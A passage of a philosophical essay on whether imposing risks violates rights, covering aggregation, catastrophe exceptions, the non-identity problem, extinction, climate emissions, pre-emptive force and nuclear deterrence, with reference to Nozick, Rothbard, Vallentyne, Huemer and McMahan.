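Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many of the alternatives to adding up losses in fact add them up under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct. Lazar offers his proposal partly as an answer to her. It differs from simple addition because headaches never outweigh a likely death. But when everyone faces a risk of death, the losses are all of the same kind, and his proposal amounts to counting expected deaths, as Fried would predict.

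These examples are mostly about whom to help, and people usually have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be saved. A rights theorist can therefore demand much more of the company than of a rescuer, perhaps that it do twenty times as much good as harm, but she would demand the same ratio for both gases.

### Nozick's exception for catastrophes

In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether rights are absolute or whether people may violate them to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

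If there is such an exception, it would permit a passer-by to break into the company's building to stop the chain-reaction gas. It might even permit her to kill an innocent person if that were the only way to save everyone else. But the exception concerns what people may do to prevent a catastrophe, not what rights the people threatened by it have. If the company wrongs anyone by releasing the gas, it does so because of the danger it imposes on them, and we have to show this without relying on the exception.

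Nozick doesn't say how bad a catastrophe must be before rights may be infringed to prevent it. If 8,000 deaths are enough, the exception covers many ordinary decisions about roads and medicine. But one may not infringe a right even to save half the world if only extinction is bad enough. Wherever the threshold is, the number of victims seems to determine whether a catastrophe meets it, so anyone who accepts the exception has accepted some adding up of harms to different people.

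He also doesn't say how likely the catastrophe must be to justify infringing a right. That is as hard to settle as how likely an act must be to kill someone before an absolute ban on killing applies. If any chance is enough, people can justify infringing almost any right by describing how respecting it might lead to disaster.

Both sides can also appeal to the exception. Suppose the company says that its chain-reaction gas will protect the world from a disease that has a ten-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Releasing the gas would reduce everyone's chance of dying from ten in a million to one in a million. This is a much better defence than profit, and it resembles Frick's defence of the vaccine. But people who never agreed to the exchange may still object that a private company made it for them, and Nozick's footnote does not help decide whether they would be right.

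### Harms that arrive after the act

A man hides a bomb under a school and sets it to explode in ten years. When it goes off, it kills a seven-year-old girl. He surely violated her right not to be killed, even though she did not exist when he set the timer.

A person can have a duty now not to do what will infringe a right later, even if a claim-right consists in a duty to its holder and nobody can owe a duty to someone who doesn't exist. The girl has the right when the bomb explodes, and the man is the one who kills her. Torpman (2016), in *Libertarianism and Climate Change*, similarly argues that if I throw radioactive waste into the ocean and someone comes into contact with it thousands of years later, I have violated his rights. Torpman recommends that libertarians count everyone who will actually exist, not only people alive today.

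Delay can make a harm less probable, because somebody may find the bomb or seal the waste in time. But then the probability matters, and the date matters only as evidence of it.

### People who owe their existence to the act

Unlike the bomber's act, large policies affect which children will exist. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A new railway or energy source changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem.

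In Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a community can use up certain resources or conserve them. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more. The people living in those worse centuries would not have existed if the community had conserved the resources, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made any of them worse off. Libertarians might reply that nobody had a right to those resources, but that reply doesn't address another of Parfit's cases, in which a community buries nuclear waste that is safe for centuries until an earthquake releases radiation and kills thousands. These victims also had lives worth living and would not have existed without the policy.

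An act can violate someone's rights without making them worse off. The lodger who reads his landlady's letters wrongs her in this way. The philosopher James Woodward gives the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still violated his right. The community that buried the waste could likewise have infringed people's rights even though it made nobody worse off.

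The cases differ because the airline could have respected the passenger's right, whereas the community could have avoided infringing its victims' rights only by ensuring that they never lived. But people have duties not to create rights they will go on to violate. For example, a man who makes a promise he knows he will break can't defend himself by saying that nobody would have had a right to complain if he hadn't promised.

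Parfit suggested that people who are glad to be alive might waive their rights against the policy that led to their existence. Torpman similarly argues that future people who are content with their lives implicitly consent to that policy. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account, where he rejects hypothetical consent and says that people implicitly consent to a kind of act by doing it themselves. A woman dying of radiation poisoning from buried waste has not consented in this way if she never buried any herself. She can be glad that she was born and still deny that she consented to being poisoned.

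Torpman also considers the reply that we should care equally about whoever will exist, without caring who they are. This would avoid the problem, but he thinks it conflicts with the libertarian view that rights belong to particular people. Another reply appeals to a positive right to an unpolluted environment, which he thinks is incompatible with full self-ownership. The philosopher John Broome suggests that one individual's emissions, unlike a government's policy, are too small to change who most people will be for a long time. Torpman points out that Broome's view could make a Sunday drive impermissible but a whole country's coal plants permissible.

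Torpman thinks some future people have valid complaints even if the non-identity problem has no general solution. They include people born soon, members of isolated communities that the policy does not affect in other ways, and people whose lives are so bad that they would rather not have lived. On his view, a single valid complaint makes an act impermissible. But if this were the only objection to burying the waste, the policy would be wrong because of a few isolated villagers and not the thousands of other people it killed.

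### People who will never exist

The earthquake's victims exist when the waste harms them. But if humanity dies out next year, the people who would have been born in 2100 will never exist, so preventing their births infringes no one's rights. If preventing someone's existence did infringe her rights, contraception would routinely infringe rights.

Causing extinction may violate the rights of everyone killed, but extinction is not itself a violation of anyone's rights. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would end and nobody would have a complaint. Someone who put a sterilising drug in the world's drinking water would infringe the rights of everyone who drank it, but not the rights of the children they would have had.

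Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history. Counting the victims whose rights are violated gives the opposite result, because with today's population the smaller war kills 7.92 billion people and the larger one kills another 80 million.

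Counting rights violations can even favour extinction. Suppose a pollutant would kill 10 billion people over the next 10,000 years without ending humanity. If future people have rights when they exist, releasing it would violate more people's rights than killing all eight billion people alive today. But hardly anyone would think that a polluter who had to choose between the two should kill everyone now. The reply that future people will have rights when they exist explains what is wrong with releasing the pollutant, but it provides no objection to ending humanity, because then there would be no future people.

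Causing human extinction would also violate a duty that is not owed to anyone, as a rich person may do by not giving to charity. It would end friendship, music, science and everything else people value that needs someone to continue it. Many philosophers also think the loss of future happy lives is bad even though nobody suffers it. If they are right, the possibility of those lives can affect what we may do, even if people who never exist have no rights.

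This gives a rights theorist a reason to distinguish the two gases. An infringement must do enough good to be justified, and any loss that belongs to nobody reduces the act's expected good. Suppose that each gas has medical benefits as great as saving 200,000 lives, and that an act must do twenty times as much good as harm. With 8,000 expected deaths, the company must do as much good as saving 160,000 lives. The allergy gas meets this requirement. But suppose that losing humanity's future, beyond the deaths themselves, would be as bad as 100 billion deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of this loss cancels benefits worth 100,000 lives. The chain-reaction gas then does only as much good as saving the other 100,000, which is not enough.

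The figure of 100 billion is only an illustration. Some people would put it at zero, because they think nobody is worse off for never having existed. Others would make it so large that it outweighs every other consideration. Longtermists, who think improving the far future is a key moral priority, often emphasise how many people the future may contain. With a figure that large, one could argue for infringing the rights of people alive today whenever doing so even slightly reduced the chance of extinction.

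A rights theorist can avoid this by treating the value of the future as a reason against a risky act, but not as a reason to infringe someone's rights. This restriction fits the purpose of rights, which are supposed to limit what people may do even for good ends. But if there is an exception for catastrophes, the restriction must stop applying at some point, and Nozick doesn't say where.

The future matters much less if only individuals' claims count. Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) argues that people typically have only extremely weak claims to be helped by efforts to prevent catastrophes, whether we judge those claims beforehand or by the outcome. Her *Longtermism and aggregation* makes the same argument about efforts to improve the far future more generally. This conclusion is a serious problem for longtermists who are sceptical about adding up claims.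 But a claim to help is weaker than a claim against being killed, so the company can't use her argument to excuse releasing the gas.

### Climate change and tiny contributions

Climate change is nearly certain to kill people, through heatwaves and floods for example, and has a smaller chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone. People disagree about how small this chance is. The philosopher Toby Ord finds it difficult to see how even 13°C of warming could directly threaten humanity's survival. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) replies that warming could do so indirectly, by contributing to wars, disease and the collapse of several social systems at once, but does not assume this is likely. McLaughlin suggests that theorists of climate justice rarely discuss extinction because they start with a safe limit on warming and ask how to share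 the work of staying within it, and the danger wouldn't arise if everyone did their share.

According to Torpman, one individual's emissions raise the temperature by only about half a billionth of a degree. They are also very unlikely to push the climate past a threshold that triggers a disaster. So if we judge each person's emissions separately, it may seem that nobody infringes anyone's rights, even if their combined effect is catastrophic.

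In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) describes a similar difficulty in medicine. It seems permissible to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure her headache, and wrong to cure many people's headaches rather than save a life. But if doctors keep taking the tiny risk, they will probably cure many headaches and cause somebody's death.

Torpman answers that even a tiny effect on another person crosses her boundary. He imagines a software fault that takes a millionth of a dollar from your bank account whenever I log in to mine more than once a week. I know about the fault, but I am too lazy to change banks. You would never notice the loss, but I am still taking your money. If everyone else does the same, you may lose your savings, since a billion extra logins a week would take $1,000 a week. You can then object to each of us, although none of us has taken enough to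 matter.

Torpman says that people who emit a certain amount implicitly consent to others' emitting as much, which lets him avoid condemning everyone who breathes or cooks. Emissions that everyone needs to survive therefore infringe no rights, but luxury emissions do, because many poor people produce none and so have not consented to anyone else's. Torpman admits the odd result that if everyone became equally rich and emitted equally large amounts, they would all have consented to one another's emissions, although the danger would be greater than ever. One could reply that children not yet born have emitted nothing and so have consented to nothing, but Torpman's treatment of the non-identity problem makes this reply hard for him to use.

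He finds no excuse for luxury emissions. Preventing a catastrophe might sometimes justify an infringement, but these emissions threaten to cause one. Compensation is impractical because nobody knows whom their emissions affect or how much, and some of the victims die. Newly planted trees absorb carbon too slowly to help the same people, though planting them might remove those people's reason for objecting.

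The discussion so far concerns actual effects, however small. On the traditional libertarian view, a merely probable infringement is not an infringement. Torpman therefore thinks that imposing a risk is wrong in itself only if people have not consented to it and it frightens them or restricts what they can do. Otherwise nobody has done wrong unless the harm occurs, and he recommends that people who take such risks insure themselves. But he also thinks that if an act crosses your boundary even trivially, you may object to it for any reason, including the danger it creates. Living people can therefore object to emissions for the sake of future generations.

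But the account faces Railton's objection that such theories are too strict about pollution and too lax about risks that cause no damage. Suppose the laboratory runs its experiment in a sealed chamber deep underground and tells nobody. On this account, the directors would do nothing wrong unless the disaster happened. Secrecy would even make the experiment easier to justify, because frightening people might be enough to make it impermissible.

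Torpman also asks whether people are entitled to use up the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Libertarian theories differ about how much of this capacity each person may take if it is a natural resource.

| Theory | How much one may take | Does the limit protect people who owe their existence to the emissions? |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean | As much as leaves enough and as good for others | Yes |
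| Left-libertarian, with equal shares | An equal share, or more with compensation | Yes |
| Nozick's right-libertarian theory | As much as leaves nobody worse off than if one had taken nothing | No |
| Radical right-libertarian | Any amount, if one violates no rights in taking it | No |

Another left-libertarian theory holds that everyone owns natural resources jointly. It would require consent from the whole world, which nobody could get. Nozick's limit is the hardest to apply, because one person's emissions by themselves may leave nobody worse off. But Torpman argues that luxury emissions are impermissible under all these theories, because they cross people's boundaries without consent.

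The theories differ more over future people. Nozick's limit compares a person's life with how that person would otherwise have fared, so it doesn't protect someone who would not otherwise have existed. The Lockean and left-libertarian limits apply to future people whoever they turn out to be. Otsuka, for example, thinks each generation must have at least as much opportunity to own resources as the first had. Knowledge and technology might compensate later generations for a damaged climate, but Torpman replies that people who die young because of the damage will not get the benefit.

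Otsuka's requirement therefore avoids the non-identity problem and protects people centuries from now, though not people who will never exist. If warming left our descendants a poorer world, they could complain that we had taken part of their share. But if it killed everyone, no later generation would exist to receive less than it was owed.

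## When may a risky act be stopped by force?

A person may have a valid complaint about a risk without having a right to stop it by force. A sick man who takes his neighbour's drug to save his life infringes her property right, but if she came home early, she could not permissibly wrestle the bottle from him and let him die. Libertarians usually hold that force is legitimate only in response to an infringement, but this doesn't imply that every infringement justifies force.

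A proscribable harm is a kind of harm that others may forbid people to cause or to risk, using force if necessary. Death and injury are proscribable, but the hurt feelings that rudeness causes are not. Even when a harm is proscribable, we still have to determine how likely or how near it must be before anyone may act, and what they may do.

Suppose the factory's tank stands in a town of 10,000 people. It has a one-in-1,000 chance of exploding during the next ten years, and an explosion would kill them all. The town could leave the owner alone and let the victims' relatives sue him after an explosion, although he couldn't pay them. It could let him keep the tank only if he insures against the damage. A court could issue an injunction ordering him to empty it. Or some of the neighbours could break in and empty it themselves.

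Insurance might make the other measures unnecessary. If each death would cost $5 million in compensation, the total would be $50 billion, and a premium equal to the expected loss would be $50 million. An owner who earns $2 million from the tank would get rid of it without anyone using force. But this remedy depends on force too, because officers would eventually close the factory if he refused to insure and ignored the fines. The remedies differ mainly in how soon someone uses force, who uses it, and what they have to prove first.

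### Waiting for an overt threat

On the most restrictive view, people may use force only against an attack that has begun or is about to begin. Rothbard built this requirement into his definition of aggression. As an article in Mises Daily explains, he thought it contradictory to believe in property rights while denying owners the right to defend their property. But he held that owners must first face "an actual or directly threatened invasion".

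He feared that a looser test would excuse force against invented dangers, and he gave other examples besides Prohibition. In a passage printed in Mises Daily, he imagines an argument that people who don't take vitamins are more irritable, that irritable people commit more crimes, and that the state should therefore force everyone to take vitamins. In another passage, quoted by Econlib, he says that if we could outlaw whatever might lead to crime, we would have a far better case for locking up all teenage males.

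Some readers of the online essay *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* share this fear about making people pay for the risks they impose. One says that anyone who wants to restrict a libertarian's freedom only has to invent an external cost. Another replies that some external costs are real, and that we need courts to settle disagreements about which ones are.

Rothbard's fear is reasonable, but in all his examples the harm depends on a later choice. Someone who lacks vitamins may still decide not to commit a crime. The tank can explode and kill its owner's neighbours without anyone making another decision, so waiting for a further overt act would not give the owner a chance to change his mind. Rothbard's examples therefore support a narrower rule than his own, because they justify waiting only when the harm depends on what someone will choose, rather than on a physical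 failure such as a corroded valve.

Immediacy may be too strict a requirement even when the harm does depend on a later choice. Another commenter on the same essay imagines that you overhear your neighbour Bob describing a plan to poison you, see a delivery of strychnine, and read notes about your schedule in his diary. The commenter thinks you could then use some force to stop him, though it would be better to show other people the evidence first, ideally in court. Rothbard could call ordering the strychnine an overt act, but the threat is not immediate, because Bob may not intend to use the poison for months.

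### Real and contingent harms

One could also exclude invented dangers by limiting the kinds of harm that count. In *Real Harms, Contingent Harms, and Restrictions to Free Exchange*, the philosopher Chris Surprenant argues that harm to third parties can justify restricting voluntary exchanges. He calls ridiculous the view of some libertarians that nobody should restrict any such exchange, even a sale of nuclear weapons. But he doesn't think every unwelcome effect on a third party is a reason to restrict trade. For example, a man may feel "yucky" when he sees a same-sex couple, but no reasonable person would make a law to spare him that feeling.

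Surprenant holds that only real harms justify limits on exchange, using a distinction he takes from Mill. Real harms do definite damage to a person's body, wellbeing, rights or interests, while contingent harms depend on things about the person that could change, such as preferences or cultural background. He rejects letting voters decide which harms count, because majorities have often supported severe injustice. He also rejects counting whatever disrupts a community's stability, which would let a town ban alcohol merely because it upsets people to know that others drink. A limit might restrict the trade or require compensation for the people the trade harms. Surprenant leaves open whether the state or private bodies should impose it.

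This distinction excludes offence but not Rothbard's vitamins, since crime does definite damage. It also concerns the kind of harm, not its likelihood. The deaths in the town would be real harms, because the harm of dying in an explosion doesn't depend on one's tastes, but they are unlikely to happen. Mill's *On Liberty* allows society to intervene where there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", so he did not require anyone to wait for the explosion, but he didn't say how large a risk must be to count as definite.

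### Vallentyne's case for early force

Vallentyne rejects the requirement of imminence altogether. In *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*, Vallentyne says that a person can have a right to kill an unjust attacker even if the attack is far in the future and unlikely to happen. What matters is the probability-weighted, or expected, harm. The paper that follows the foreword gives three conditions that are together enough to make force permissible, as far as the person it is used on is concerned:

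1. The force lowers the expected harm to the defender from other people's intrusions on her rights.
2. She has no alternative that would lower it as much, infringe nobody else's rights, and be better for the person she attacks.
3. The harm she does him is proportionate.

The first condition covers only harm that will go uncompensated. If a careless neighbour will pay in full for the window he is likely to break, nobody may use force on him to protect it.

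The third condition depends on how responsible the person is for the danger. In Vallentyne's example, a man is about to turn on a light, and neither he nor anyone in his position could know that the switch will set off a bomb. The bomb would do a woman 10 units of harm. She can accept that harm, avoid all of it by doing him 10 units of harm, or do him two units and suffer only one. The last option causes the least total harm, three units, so she may do him two units of harm but not 10. If he were fully responsible for the harm, the permitted total would rise by the 10 units he was about to impose, so she could do him 10.

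To apply this to the tank, let a death count as 1,000 units. The expected harm to the town is

10,000 deaths × 1,000 units × 1/1,000 = 10,000 units,

which is the same as for ten certain deaths. Suppose the owner blocks the door, and the neighbours can either overpower him or shoot him.

| | Harm to the owner | Expected harm to the town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the tank alone | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
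| Overpower him and empty the tank | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Shoot him and empty the tank | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Vallentyne's paper covers only self-defence, so a neighbour acting under it may count only the danger to herself, which is one unit and too little to justify even overpowering the owner. In a rough draft, *Defense of Self and Others against Culpable Rights-Violators*, Vallentyne extends the view to defending others. If the neighbour may add up the danger to the whole town, she may overpower the owner even if he could not have known what was in the tank. If overpowering him were impossible, she could shoot him.

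If the owner knows about the danger and is fully responsible for it, the limit on the total rises to 10,005 units. Shooting him is then proportionate even if the neighbours could overpower him, but it is still impermissible because it is unnecessary. The draft goes further and removes the proportionality limit for people who are fully to blame for violating rights.

Vallentyne sees no difference in principle between someone who is 90 per cent likely to attack in two minutes and someone who is 90 per cent likely to attack in two years. In his view, the timing matters only because people with two years usually have gentler ways to protect themselves, so the second condition will more often rule out drastic force. He thinks even a 1 per cent chance of an attack in ten years can justify some force.

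### Innocent owners, bad estimates and too many defenders

An owner who could not have known about the danger seems as innocent as a passer-by, and Otsuka and the philosopher Jeff McMahan think that nobody may harm such an owner in self-defence. Vallentyne agrees that the two are equally innocent, but replies that only the owner endangers someone's rights. He thinks the owner's lack of responsibility greatly reduces how much harm others may do to him, but still allows some.

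This is plausible if the man is about to set off the bomb, but less plausible for a small risk, since a tank like this one will probably never hurt anybody. Suppose 1,000 towns each had such a tank and could remove the danger only by shooting the owner. They would kill 1,000 owners to prevent, on average, one explosion, and about 999 of them would never have harmed anyone. This saves lives overall, but Vallentyne believes in a near-absolute prohibition on harming innocent bystanders. It is hard to say why the 999 have lost that protection unless exposing people to a risk itself infringes their rights. His view therefore seems to need something like a right against risk.

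Defenders can also get the probabilities wrong. Vallentyne holds that what is permissible depends on the objective probabilities at the time, not on what the defender believes, so someone who shoots the owner because of a sincere miscalculation has wronged him. He adds that if determinism is true, these probabilities are all zero or one, and "one in 1,000" only reflects our limited knowledge. He concedes that our knowledge is very limited and that in practice it may be best to use force only against attacks that are imminent, highly likely or already under way. As practical advice, this is close to Rothbard's rule, but it works badly for a tank that gives no warning.

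The problem gets worse when many people judge for themselves. Suppose a tank is harmless, and each of 100 neighbours independently has a 2 per cent chance of mistakenly concluding that she must act. The chance that at least one of them attacks the owner is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

Vallentyne has no direct reply to this. He says that his principle settles only whether the defender wrongs the person she attacks. Her attack may still wrong other people if it endangers them. He also leaves open what the law should allow and with what safeguards. But an armed neighbour who understands little chemistry is himself a danger to innocent people, so the same principle might let others use force on him, and still others use force on them. Nozick let the protective agency stop the man who read tea leaves for much the same reason. Vallentyne's view seems to need an authority whose judgement prevails when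 defenders disagree.

Vallentyne also raises a problem in the draft that he says he cannot yet solve. Because proportionality applies to each intruder separately, a defender might be allowed to kill any number of innocent intruders, one after another, to save herself.

### The model of an injunction

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein models his account of pre-emptive prohibition on the injunction. An injunction lets a court stop someone before he has done any damage, without treating him as a criminal. The person asking for one must generally show that he is likely to wrong her and that money afterwards would not be an adequate remedy. He can answer her evidence, and the court punishes him only if he disobeys. If the order is temporary, the court may also make her promise to cover his losses if it turns out to be unjustified.

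This procedure suits the tank case. Nobody can compensate the dead, so there is good reason not to wait for the harm. The neighbours must present evidence that a sceptical judge can test, which gives some protection against invented dangers. One court also decides for everyone, so the owner's safety no longer depends on his most easily alarmed neighbour.

It is less clear that the neighbours would win. An explosion with a one-in-1,000 chance is not likely in the ordinary sense, so a judge who required likelihood would refuse the injunction. If the judge accepted a lower probability because so many people could die, she would be weighing probability against harm, as Vallentyne does. The person seeking an injunction also normally bears the burden of proof, which could again reward the owner for staying ignorant. The court could avoid this by requiring only a credible case from the neighbours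 and then asking the owner to show that the tank is safe.

### Huemer's argument for an intrusive state

An injunction also takes time, so it helps only if someone discovers the danger early enough to go to court. In a blog post, *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), Huemer worries that future technology may make this impossible. As technology advances, people can produce larger effects at lower cost, and almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues long enough, he argues, one person will be able to destroy humanity cheaply and easily. He imagines a device that lets a non-expert make a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. He is nearly certain that if everyone could use such a device, humanity would be gone within a year.

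He assumes only that people differ, not that they are especially wicked. If one owner in 100 billion would use the device in a given year, then with eight billion owners the chance of extinction would be about 8 per cent a year. Humanity would have about a one-in-3,000 chance of surviving a century.

Huemer considers restricting only the most dangerous technologies, but doubts anyone could identify all of them in advance. He also considers building defences, but thinks destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. During the Cold War, he says, the United States warned the Soviet Union that it would answer a missile defence system by building more missiles. The remaining option is to monitor everybody closely, especially government officials, so that others can step in as soon as someone tries to destroy the world. Huemer calls this tyranny and asks his readers for a better alternative.

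A libertarian can't easily reply that most owners of the device would never use it. Even someone with a one-in-100-billion chance of killing eight billion people in a year imposes an expected 0.08 deaths, about as much as a one-in-12 chance of killing one person. On Vallentyne's view, if others may count the danger to everyone, this would surely justify watching him. Rothbard's rule doesn't help here, because the owner's first overt act might be using the device.

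But these figures apply only to people who have the device. Monitoring everyone else would intrude on bystanders, so a defender of liberty can argue for controlling the device and leaving other people alone. One reader suggests equipping dangerous machines with software that raises an alarm or shuts them down if somebody misuses them. Huemer replies that people would learn to disable the software. Another reader would make manufacturers liable for what their customers do, so that they check buyers carefully. This works like compulsory insurance, and may fail if the damage is too large for any manufacturer to pay for.

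Other readers object that states have destroyed whole peoples and are an existential risk themselves. Huemer accepts that governments create such risks, but thinks a large group will almost never choose to destroy itself, while some individual among billions will. This is a good reply if large groups make the decisions, but a surveillance state might leave them to a few officials. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* also argues for liberty, partly because it is hard to predict which technologies will help or harm, dangerous ones can also protect us, and the people who would steer their development have motives besides improving the world. One critic of the essay accepts all of this but thinks we can still often be confident that controlling a particular technology would reduce the risk.

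Huemer's argument also relies on counting future people. If eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, another 100 trillion people will live over the next million years. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Someone who thinks that people who never exist have no rights would count only the 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, which is still a great many.

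A reader points out that future people would live under the tyranny too. If it made their lives half as good, that would be as bad as losing 50 trillion of them. By that measure, tyranny would be worth it only if it more than doubled humanity's chance of a long future. It easily could if a free society had only a one-in-3,000 chance of lasting a century, but not if controlling the devices raised that chance above one in two.

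## Do nuclear weapons and nuclear power violate the rights of those they endanger?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, which could kill hundreds of millions of people. Nuclear power stations also endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Some libertarians would ban the weapons but permit the power stations, although in both cases the owners cannot limit the damage to people who deserve it.

### Weapons that nobody can aim

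In *War, Peace, and the State*, Rothbard (1963) starts his case against nuclear weapons with an example in which Smith steals Jones's property. Rothbard argues that Jones may use force to get it back, but he may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch Smith. If he does, he is at least as much an aggressor as Smith, and the people in the crowd may use force against him. Rothbard considers this rule absolute, so it applies however just Jones's cause is.

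Someone with a bow or rifle can hit an attacker and nobody else. Rothbard thinks this is impossible with a nuclear weapon and concludes that nobody may use one, except against a vast area inhabited entirely by criminals.

Weapons have become more accurate since he wrote. An American Polaris missile would then have missed its target by more than a mile half the time. The United States now has a bomb that lands within 100 feet of its target at least half the time and can be set to 2 per cent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Using one against a warship in the middle of the ocean might kill only the ship's crew. But this possibility does little to justify existing arsenals. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, says that whether a state may possess nuclear weapons depends on why it keeps them and how it would probably use them. He adds that even defenders of deterrence don't claim that threatening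 such marginal uses is enough to deter an enemy.

Rothbard also condemns threats to use nuclear weapons, and even the weapons' existence. His argument supports the first conclusion better than the second. The non-aggression principle forbids threats, and a government that promises to destroy a city in retaliation threatens residents who have attacked nobody. But Rothbard later held that people may use force only against an overt act. A state's storing a few bombs in a warehouse, with no plan to use them, is no more an overt act than keeping the explosive in the cellar.

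In a passage quoted by Econlib, he calls for joint disarmament, a remedy that also fits badly with the idea that possessing nuclear weapons is aggression. A thief has to return what he stole without waiting for other thieves to do the same. Likewise, if possessing the weapons violated people's rights, each government would have to give them up immediately, whatever its rivals did.

In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Block and Block (2000) try to explain why merely possessing a nuclear weapon is enough to violate others' rights. They ask whether anyone could use a weapon purely for defence. A pistol in a drawer passes this test, and so does a bazooka, because its owner can in principle hit only the attacker. A hydrogen bomb in a city fails, even if its owner considers it a work of art and only wants to look at it, though he may keep the empty casing.

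Block and Block hold that the more crowded a place is, the less powerful the weapons that people may own there. If Jupiter had only 1,000 inhabitants, evenly spread out, each of them could keep an atom bomb in the basement. In a world as crowded as a full telephone booth, even pistols might be illegal. They admit that people could use a hydrogen bomb defensively to destroy a meteor, but they would require anyone who wanted a bomb for this purpose to own a suitable rocket too.

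This test makes the legality of a weapon depend on whether it has a legitimate use, not on how likely it is to hurt anyone. Suppose a mining company buys the art lover's bomb to dig a harbour on an uninhabited coast, and stores it in the same basement until the work begins. The bomb now has a harmless use, but the neighbours are in as much danger as before. Block and Block could insist that the company store it on the coast, but their reason would have to be that the bomb might explode in the basement, which is an appeal to risk. They run into the same problem when they ask how far a trigger must be from the rest of the bomb. They leave this to the judgement of a reasonable person, who would presumably want to know how easily someone could put the parts together.

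Libertarians disagree about whether nuclear weapons have a defensive use. A writer in Mises Wire criticises a fellow libertarian for treating a hydrogen bomb as just as legitimate a means of self-defence as a slingshot. One could defend treating the bomb this way by saying that it protects its owner by deterring attacks, even if it never explodes.

### Holding a city hostage

A government that relies on nuclear deterrence threatens terrible retaliation if its rival attacks, and hopes never to carry out the threat. The philosopher Steven Lee compares this policy to holding hostages. The government threatens millions of its rival's residents to control their rulers, much as a kidnapper threatens a child to control her father. Neither the child nor the residents have attacked anybody, and their safety depends on what somebody else decides.

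The comparison isn't perfect, because the residents live at home and may never think about the missiles. But someone can hold a person hostage without confining her. Suppose a man secretly puts explosives under a woman's house and tells her brother he will set them off unless the brother pays him. The brother pays, the man removes the explosives, and the woman never finds out. Surely he has wronged her as well as her brother. She is in much the same position as the sleeper in the roulette case, except that the man uses the danger to her as leverage.

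New Oxford Review's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* supports the principle that "one may not intend what one may not do" with the example of a bank robber holding a hostage. The robber may hope that he never has to shoot, but he intends to shoot if he must. On this view, nuclear deterrence is wrong because it involves a similar intention to kill innocent people, even if nobody ever acts on it.

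Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that this principle has exceptions, and that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He imagines a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only if it intends to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff. Retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. But if the nation forms the intention, there will very probably be no attack and no retaliation. The intention matters mainly because of its effect on the enemy, and not, as is usual, because it leads to the act.

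Kavka assumes that the consequences determine what to do when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake. He points out that this agrees with Nozick and others who allow exceptions to rights in a catastrophe. He also draws the awkward conclusion that a rational and morally good leader couldn't form the required intention to fire, because she would know that she would have conclusive reasons not to fire when the time came.

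McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, opposes nuclear deterrence but also rejects the argument from intention. If it is absolutely wrong to intend to use the weapons, he argues, then successfully deterring an attack is as wrong as destroying a city, which is absurd. If it isn't absolutely wrong, the benefits of deterrence might outweigh it. He also thinks that the argument condemns the wrong policies. In Sinceria, one of his imaginary countries, the leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. In Incertia, the leaders have deliberately left the question open, but might still retaliate under pressure. Because Incertia's threat is less credible, its enemy is more likely to attack. McMahan gives no figures, but these would fit his description:

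| | Sinceria | Incertia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the enemy attacks | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of retaliation after an attack | 90% | 40% |
| Chance that the country uses its weapons | 0.9% | 4% |

The argument from intention condemns Sinceria and not Incertia, although Incertia is more than four times as likely to kill the enemy's population.

In another of McMahan's examples, a head of state has sole control of the weapons and is certain he would never use them. His officers don't know this, and they intend to fire if he orders it. The bluff puts nobody in the enemy's cities at risk and probably saves millions of his own people. McMahan thinks bluffing would be his duty, even though the officers have the intention that is supposed to make deterrence wrong. He still uses the enemy's people as leverage, like a captor holding a hostage with an empty gun. If McMahan is right about this case,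 their complaint about being used is weak compared with a complaint about being in danger.

McMahan therefore argues instead that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong to support a policy that carries such a risk. Citizens of a democracy who support deterrence authorise their leaders to use the weapons, so they risk having mass murder committed in their name. People can take the risk that they will later do something deliberately, as a man with an explosive temper does when he buys a gun. McMahan doesn't treat the principle as absolute. Deterrence might be permissible if giving it up would have much worse consequences, and the strength of the objection depends partly on the size of the risk.

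His argument concerns what citizens ought not to do, but it is easy to restate in terms of rights. The people in the enemy's cities have a right not to be killed, and the policy exposes them, without their consent, to a risk of being killed.

### When the threat makes people safer

A defender of deterrence can reply that it may lower the danger to the people it threatens. Suppose that if one country gave up its missiles, there would be a 3 per cent chance of its rival starting a conventional war in the next decade, and that the war would kill a tenth of the people in the rival's own cities. Each resident would then have a 0.3 per cent chance of dying in it. If keeping the missiles prevents that war but carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange that kills everyone in those cities, it cuts each resident's risk of death by two-thirds. Deterrence is then the better prospect for them,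 much like the riskier vaccine in Frick's example.

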